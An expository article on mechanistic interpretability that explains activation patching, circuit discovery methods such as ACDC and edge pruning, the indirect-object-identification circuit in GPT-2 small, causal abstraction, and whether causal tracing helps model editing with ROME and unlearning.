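# What localisation and circuit methods can and cannot explain about neural networks

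## How localisation and circuit methods work

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by finding out what its internal parts do. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good, but nobody decides what any one weight is for. In the 1980s, a researcher could still read a small network by eye. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, arguably the first study of this kind, because Rumelhart and his co-authors inspected every activation and weight in the network they had trained.

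To explain a behaviour of a modern language model, researchers look for the few parts of the network that matter to it. Localisation assigns a function or a piece of information to a restricted part of the network. Circuit analysis also traces how such parts pass information to one another to produce the behaviour. How much these methods can explain is still in dispute, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers have produced fairly neat diagrams of the parts behind some behaviours but not others, and it is unclear whether this depends on the behaviour or on how a network happens to carry it out.

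### The residual stream and the computation graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

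In between, the model keeps one long vector for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding:

- An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at each position up to that point. How well the query matches a key decides how much weight that position gets, and the head adds the weighted mix of values, after one more linear map, to the current position's stream. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a token, they mean that this weight is large.
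- An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a small network with one hidden layer of neurons and adds the result.

In the notation of Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, slightly simplified, layer $i$ performs the update

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} a_{i,h}(x_i) + m_i(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

where $a_{i,h}$ is the output of head $h$, $m_i$ is the output of the MLP block, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the layer's heads have made their additions. Applying this layer after layer, from the initial encoding $x_0$ onwards, gives the final state as one long sum:

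$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_i \sum_h a_{i,h}(x_i) + \sum_i m_i(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Both formulas ignore bias terms and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component reads it. If we again ignore normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the final state, so each term in the sum raises or lowers each logit by its own amount. We can therefore ask how much a given head contributed to a given answer.

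The sum also lets us describe the model as a graph. Each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so each term can be treated as a separate connection. If a component computes $f(a+b)$, the graph has one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers commonly use to test these methods, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph. Of these, 31,320 end at attention heads (which have three inputs each, for query, key and value), 1,014 end at MLP blocks and 157 end at the output.

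A researcher chooses how to represent the model as a graph before looking for anything in it. The nodes could be whole layers, single neurons, or a separate copy of each head for every token position. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the edges must be faithful to the model's computation, but that this requirement does not fully determine them.

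### Ablation and patching

The crudest way to test whether a component matters is to remove it. Zero ablation does this by setting the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset, in which case the model breaks for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. For example, if a head's output always encodes both that a name belongs in this position and which name it is, averaging over sentences with different names removes only the information about which name it is.

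Both are cases of one measurement, which statisticians call an indirect effect. Run the model on an input $x$, let an internal quantity $z$ take its natural value $z_1$, and record some output measure $m$. Then force $z$ to another value $z_2$ and record $m$ again:

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

The $do$ marks that the experimenter sets the value by hand.

Activation patching takes $z_2$ from a run of the same model on a different prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs it again on one of them, overwriting one component's activation with the value saved from the other, and checks whether the answer moves between "Paris"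 and "Rome". Repeating this for every head or layer shows where the difference between the prompts matters.

Patching can go in either direction. Restoring (or denoising) puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to bring back the right answer. Corrupting (or noising) puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean one was necessary. The two tests can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a toy circuit in which component C depends on A and B. If C requires both, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C requires only one of them, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no harm because B is still clean. An experimenter who patches one component at a time in only one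 direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

Restoring a clean activation from a late layer can bring back the answer without revealing any of the earlier steps, because that activation already contains the results of those steps. Patching also detects only components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that process which politician is named, but misses any that only represent that the answer should be a country, since those do the same thing in both runs.

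To compare components, researchers usually score a patch by logit difference (LD), the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and normalise it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that restoring the activation did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the clean behaviour in full. Take some invented logits for the two landmarks:

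| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 13 | +4 |
| Corrupted | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Corrupted, with one head restored | 15 | 16 | −1 |

The effect is $(-1+6)/(4+6) = 0.5$, so patching this one head closes half of the gap, but the result depends heavily on the measure. The patched model still prefers "Rome", so counting correct answers would give the head a score of zero. If these two cities were the only candidates, the probability of "Paris" would rise from 0.2% to 27%, against 98% in the clean run, giving a normalised effect of 0.27. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit difference for exploratory work because components add to logits directly, whereas probability exaggerates changes near the point where the model's preferred answer switches. However, a patch that simply damages the model can also increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong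 answer's logit, and so look like a partial repair.

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through another head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these cases. To measure a head's direct effect on a receiver (such as the logits or another head's query), they swap that head's output for its value on the other prompt and freeze every other head at its original value. MLP blocks between the head and the receiver recompute as normal. They record the input the receiver would now get, then rerun the original prompt with only that input changed.

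All of this is expensive, since each measurement takes another run of the model and GPT-2 small alone has over 32,000 edges. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ with clean activation $z_u$ and corrupted activation $z_u'$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ (any measure of how badly the model does) is

$$(z_u' - z_u)^{\top} \nabla_v L$$

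that is, the size of the swap multiplied by how steeply the loss responds to $v$'s input at the clean point. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole graph. The price is that a network isn't linear. On a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with real patches and found a fairly weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimate fails worst where the loss is flat at the clean point but changes further along. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, a variant with the name EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients); five blends were enough in their tests.

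### What makes a subgraph a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. To test one, they run the model on a clean prompt, leave the circuit's edges alone and feed corrupted activations through all the others. The input to each node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z_u' \,\right]$$

with $i_e = 1$ if the edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Some studies use mean or zero ablation for the excluded part instead, so a score always belongs to a circuit together with a way of switching off the rest.

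Wang and colleagues set out three tests. In these tests, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $F$ is the average logit difference on the task.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the model, meaning that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Later work mostly reports faithfulness as a fraction with the same form as the patching effect above. It is 0 when everything runs on corrupted activations and 1 when the circuit matches the model.

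A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which suffices for a logit difference of 4. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit but only half of the explanation. Knocking out that sub-circuit reveals the omission, because the proposed circuit's logit difference drops to 0 while the model's stays at 4. The test for completeness therefore requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. All but the smallest circuits have too many subsets to try, so in practice researchers sample them.

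A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary nodes. For each node $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other nodes such that removing $v$ after $K$ has a large effect, meaning that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is high. Removing $K$ first accounts for redundancy. In the example with two parallel sub-circuits, no single node looks important until the other sub-circuit is removed.

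### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues tried these tests on indirect object identification (IOI), which remains the standard example. The task uses sentences like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

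The team worked backwards from the logits, using path patching at each step to find the heads that fed the ones they already had. For the replacement activations they used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, in which no name repeats. The result was a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the order in which the model computes them:

- Two *previous token heads* act at the word after the first "John" ("went") and copy information about "John" to it.
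- Three *duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Four *induction heads* also act at the second "John", but attend to "went", relying on what the previous token heads left there. Elsewhere such heads continue repeated sequences (after A B … A they favour B). In this circuit their output serves as another pointer to the first "John".
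- Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal and write it into the queries of the name movers, which then give less weight to "John".
- Three *name mover heads* attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
- Two *negative name mover heads* do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that they hedge against confident mistakes.
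- Eight *backup name mover heads* take over the copying when the regular name movers are ablated.

The evidence for these roles is uneven. The name movers are the best case: their average attention to the right name was 0.59, and when the team simulated a head attending perfectly to a name, that name came out among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads the team could even take apart what the signal contains. They patched in outputs from sentences where the position of the first "John" or the identity of the repeated name differed, and the resulting logit difference came close to

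$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted name. So these heads mostly pass on where the unwanted name stands, and only secondarily which name it is. The duplicate token and induction heads got fewer checks, and Wang and colleagues list the ones they skipped for lack of time.

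The circuit did well on faithfulness. Run by itself, it reached 87% of the model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. It also passed the minimality test, though some heads only barely qualified. Once the right set of other heads had been removed, removing any given head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit failed on completeness. Removing random subsets, or a whole class of heads, left circuit and model in rough agreement. But when the team searched greedily for the worst subset, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly all of the original 3.56. These sets mixed heads from different classes and had no obvious interpretation. A smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads and with only the clearest members of the other classes, was at least as faithful as the full one (a shortfall of about 0.1)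 but failed even the easier completeness checks. A good faithfulness score is therefore easy to get, and a circuit can have one while leaving out much of what the model does.

The explanation did support a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

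They also left all the MLP blocks running. Knocking out any one block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later blocks together reversed the model's preference between the names. The team therefore explained how attention heads route a name to the output, given that everything else keeps working.

Finding the circuit also took a lot of work. When Zhang and Nanda later patched the same model's heads one at a time, using logit difference as the measure, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

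### Automated discovery

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output towards the input. At each node, it tries deleting each incoming edge in turn by replacing what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. It then measures the KL divergence, or how much the subgraph's predicted probability distribution differs from the full model's. If the deletion increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

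Testing edges one by one is slow in larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all edges with the gradient estimate and keeps the top $k$. Edge pruning, described in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), learns which edges to keep. It gives each edge a value between 0 (corrupted activation) and 1 (clean activation), trains all the values together to match the model's output with as few edges as possible, and then rounds each value to 0 or 1. The method scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found a circuit for a Boolean expression task that used only 0.04% of them. Researchers must still work out what those roughly 1,500 edges do.

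Which method is best depends on how the circuits are evaluated. Syed and colleagues reported that EAP beat ACDC at recovering the edges of hand-made circuits, but Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares how well the circuits perform when run, and finds that ACDC does better. In models above 160 million parameters, at equal circuit size, EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy and ACDC circuits kept 79–99%. One reason is that ranking edges independently can select edges that don't form a connected circuit. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by growing the circuit greedily along the ranked edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach on models of up to 4 billion parameters, taking the smallest circuit that reaches 85%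 faithfulness.

The benchmark in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes, and attribution methods and trained masks performed best on it. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2–15% figure, and how one selects edges from the scores probably matters as much as the scores themselves. None of these methods shows what a component computes or rules out that a quite different subgraph would have passed the same test.

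### Features, superposition and causal abstraction

The architecture defines the parts discussed so far, but what a network represents need not match them. A feature is a property that the network is said to represent, such as "this text is French" or "this name has occurred before". Researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed vector $d$ in activation space, and that the dot product $a \cdot d$ gives the feature's strength in an activation $a$. If the direction coincides with one neuron, a researcher can find the feature by looking at that neuron. Often, though, the feature is a weighted combination of many neurons, each of which also contributes to other features.

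Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by assigning features to overlapping directions. For example, a plane can hold three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, reading along A gives 1 and reading along B or C gives −0.5. Setting negative values to zero then gives the correct value for all three. When A and B are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active together. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many directions that interfere only slightly.

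A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a separate network, trained on the activations of the model under study, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary:

$$a \approx b + \sum_j f_j(a)\, d_j, \qquad f_j(a) \ge 0$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths $f_j$, so most of the strengths are zero on any one input. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a given $f_j$ is large and try to name the feature. They can also use these features, instead of heads or neurons, as the nodes of a circuit.

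Causal abstraction comes at the problem from the other side. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of how the task might be solved, then checks whether the network matches it, in the sense that intervening on a variable in the simple model has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding part of the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The researcher picks a part of the network as the supposed home of $S$ and runs an interchange intervention. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the simple model, replacing the base value of $S$ with the source value 9 changes the output from 6 to 12. In the network, the researcher patches the chosen part with its activation from the source input. If the network also outputs 12, the two agree on this pair. Interchange intervention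 accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree:

$$IIA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{patched network's output} = \text{altered causal model's output}\right]$$

This is a stricter test than faithfulness. A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without anyone knowing what its parts represent, whereas a high accuracy here supports a specific claim about which variable a part of the network carries. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activation space and looks for the variable along the new axes, so the part need not be a component. On MIB's tasks for locating causal variables, Mueller and colleagues found that this method did best and that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. The comparison isn't quite even, because distributed alignment search trains on the variable it is looking for and a sparse autoencoder does not.

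## What it means to say that a function is in one place

Researchers use patching, circuit discovery and distributed alignment search to make claims about where something happens in a network. They call the result "localised" in each case, but the word covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### Reading, intervening and editing

One claim is that a few units contain some information, meaning that a researcher can read it from them. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property (say, which sport an athlete plays) from the activations of a chosen part of the network. If the probe does well on new examples, that part contains the information, but the network may not use it, and many other parts may contain it too. To claim that the information is mainly in one part, a researcher has to train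 equally powerful probes on other parts and find that they do worse.

Saying that a function is in one place can also mean that intervening on a few units changes the behaviour. Ablation and patching provide evidence for this, but the results always depend on the prompts, the replacement activations and the output measure. This evidence doesn't show what the units represent or whether intervening on other units would have the same effect. It also doesn't show which weights are responsible, because an activation depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

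The last claim is that editing a few parameters changes what the model knows. To test this, a researcher alters some weights and checks that the model gives the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and still answers unrelated questions as before. Success shows that editing this region is enough to change the behaviour. It doesn't show that the old knowledge was stored there, because an edit can override information from elsewhere. It also doesn't rule out that editing another region would have worked just as well.

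The three claims would tend to agree in a near-decomposable system, whose parts interact only weakly, but a trained network may not be one. Each claim also depends on a choice of units (weights, neurons, heads, layers), a coordinate system for describing activations, and a limit on how many units the supposed location may include. If the limit is high enough, any function counts as localised. Limits in different units are also hard to compare, because a single direction in activation space counts as one coordinate but can involve every neuron in a layer.

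### A variable spread over two neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced distributed alignment search, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network receives two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

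$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. The output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive.

| $p$ | $q$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

A probe could read $p$ from the first neuron alone, since $h_1$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p = 1$. But an interchange intervention on that neuron fails. For example, suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If only the first neuron carried $p$, copying its value from the source would have the same effect as changing the base input to (1, 1), and the output would be "true". Instead, the sum is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the output stays "false". Part of the effect of $p$ goes through the second neuron, and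 the first neuron also carries some information about $q$.

Now rotate the hidden activations by −20°:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2$$

Multiplying this out gives $y_1 = p$ and $y_2 = q$. Copying $y_1$ from the source and rotating back sets the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, and the network correctly outputs "true". The same swap works for every pair of inputs. So $p$ takes up two neurons or one coordinate of the same network, depending on how we describe it. Under superposition, the same would be true of most features.

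We can make the same network compute "or" instead of "and" by lowering the threshold from 1.8 to 0.5. We can also keep the threshold at 1.8 and multiply either both output weights or all four first-layer weights by 4. Since each of these edits works, the success of one doesn't show that "and" was stored in the place we edited.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by training, and Geiger and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with it on two tasks. In one, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were both matching or both mismatched, and the search found coordinates for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal". In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, and the search found a location for the relation between the two words. Closer analysis showed that this location contained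 the identities of the two words, not the relation itself, so even a perfect score leaves some doubt about which variable a location contains.

In the original method, researchers also have to search for the number of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the idea to the language model Alpaca, learns this number together with the rotation. Both versions use only linear changes of coordinates, and allowing non-linear ones creates other problems.

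### Causal tracing

Facts are the most studied test case for all three claims, because a short prompt can elicit one and the answer is often a single word. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching in the restoring direction, with noise in place of a second prompt. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the experimenter adds random noise to the encodings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". The experimenter then restores the state at one token and one layer to its value from the run without noise. The state's score is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

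Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. States just before the output also had large effects, as expected, but such a strong effect this early was unexpected. At this early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When the team froze the MLP blocks at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lower layers no longer helped, so the effect of those layers must depend on the MLP blocks that follow them.

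Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLP blocks look up properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, so they weren't claiming that each fact has its own layer.

### Editing a fact with ROME

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second of the two weight matrices in one layer's MLP block. ROME treats this matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. The key $k$ is the vector of hidden neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the output $Wk$, which contains properties of the subject.

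To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" by averaging over random preceding texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it updates the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

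Here $C$ records which keys commonly occur together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is one column times one row.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. The edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answer should stay the same, it still preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three measures. ROME worked best at the last subject token and in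 the middle layers, and its results on rewordings peaked at layer 18, close to the site that causal tracing had found.

However, the edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. So what people would call one fact may be several items in the model, which makes it less clear what the tracing has located.

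### Whether tracing scores predict the best layer to edit

In these results, tracing and editing agree on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether they also agree for individual facts. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, and its successor MEMIT edits several early layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20. If edits work best where a fact is stored, these facts should be harder to change at layer 6.

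The team took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one through the MLP layers, and ran ROME at nine different layers. They measured success by how far an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression across layers edited with ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

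These percentages exaggerate the case a little. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, and tracing had little left to explain. But the result doesn't depend on this. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and gave all the editing methods four other goals:

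- bringing back the answer that the model gives to the noised prompt;
- erasing a fact;
- strengthening a fact;
- forcing the right answer out of a noised prompt.

Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when the task was to force the right answer out of a noised prompt, which has little practical use and copies the set-up of causal tracing.

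Hase and colleagues offer a tentative explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong edit in one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable. Hase and colleagues still find that conjecture puzzling, because they cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, while Meng and colleagues cite evidence that it changes little.

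Causal tracing helped identify a type of component (MLP blocks) and a token position (the end of the subject) that are good for editing on average, but it did not help choose which layer to edit for a given fact.

### Editing at random sites

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit is evidence that the behaviour is located at the edited site. They started from an earlier result in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Researchers had trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, then shifted the activations of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes in the direction of true answers. This made the model's answers more truthful.

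Wang and Veitch first applied the same kind of shift to 16 sets of 16 random heads as a control. Shifting the selected heads worked far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and shifting random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have considered this enough evidence to report that truthfulness is localised in the 16 heads.

They then replaced the fixed shift with the best edit they could find, by training a small change, restricted to the chosen heads, to make truthful answers more probable relative to false ones. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as the same training without the restriction. But it often worked just as well at the random heads, including sets that had looked useless before. When they trained the change at a single head, 5 of 24 randomly drawn heads matched the unrestricted training, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

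Wang and Veitch suggest that the first comparison was misleading because the probe and the shift come from the same activation statistics. A head on which the probe does badly also gets a badly estimated shift. The selected heads kept a slight advantage in multiple-choice scores, however, so they may be special in some weaker sense.

A trained edit adds new information to the model, so it shows what a site can be made to do, which may have little to do with its normal role. The experiment therefore shows that a successful edit is very weak evidence that truthfulness has a location in Alpaca, unless the researcher has tried equally well-optimised edits of the same size elsewhere. It doesn't prove that truthfulness has no location in the model.

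### Testing the reply that these are different questions

Hase and colleagues interpret their own result cautiously. Causal tracing is about where activations carry a fact while the model runs, and editing is about where a change to the weights best alters the output. If these are different questions, a mismatch between the answers doesn't refute either one. This interpretation is reasonable, but it also means that editing results can't count against localisation claims, and there are few other ways to test them.

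We can examine the reply by asking whether knowing where a fact really is helps an editor. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models for which they did know. They continued training two OLMo language models (1 and 7 billion parameters) on text that included the personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups, and training on the text about each group could change only 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random for that group. Unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget something, then had to remove the details of three groups and keep the rest.

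The team used a measure called AUC to score how well each method targeted the right weights. AUC is the probability that a random weight from the true set shows more sign of the edit than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For e-mail addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method that was allowed to change only the true weights scored 0.915. But SimNPO suppressed the addresses in the model's outputs almost as well as the oracle did.

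It mattered more when the team tried to recover the addresses by fine-tuning each model on other people's details and then prompting it repeatedly for the forgotten ones. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose layers or modules before editing, leaked a large share. But SimNPO protected phone numbers and driving licences as well as the oracle did.

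The reply is about half right, because location matters little for changing what a model outputs but can matter a good deal for removing information permanently. Hase and colleagues tested erasure, but only through the model's outputs. The storage in these models is artificial, though. Each group's details are confined to a small, randomly scattered share of the weights, so they are localised at the level of single weights but spread across all the layers.

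Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found something similar in ordinary models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared editing the components that most affect the output, found by causal tracing and attribution patching, with editing the MLP layers that look facts up. For facts about athletes, they identified these layers as those where a probe for the athlete's sport rapidly becomes accurate. Edits to the components that most affect the output often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the team asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the original facts.

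One explanation is that different methods select different kinds of component. Methods that measure effects on the output tend to find components that extract and format an answer, and changing those leaves the underlying information in place. On this explanation, causal tracing is a poor guide to editing because it mixes up different stages of recall, and a better account of those stages would help. In the athletes' case, what a probe could read was a better guide to durable edits than effects on the output.

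### Localisation claims in 2026

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing method that selects a block of adjacent layers by tracing each model separately. In Qwen3, the tracing peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The benefit of choosing layers this way can be small. For Gemma3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. The choice made more difference on a harder test of generalisation, where the scores were 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3 respectively. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) selects layers by their gradients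 instead of by tracing.

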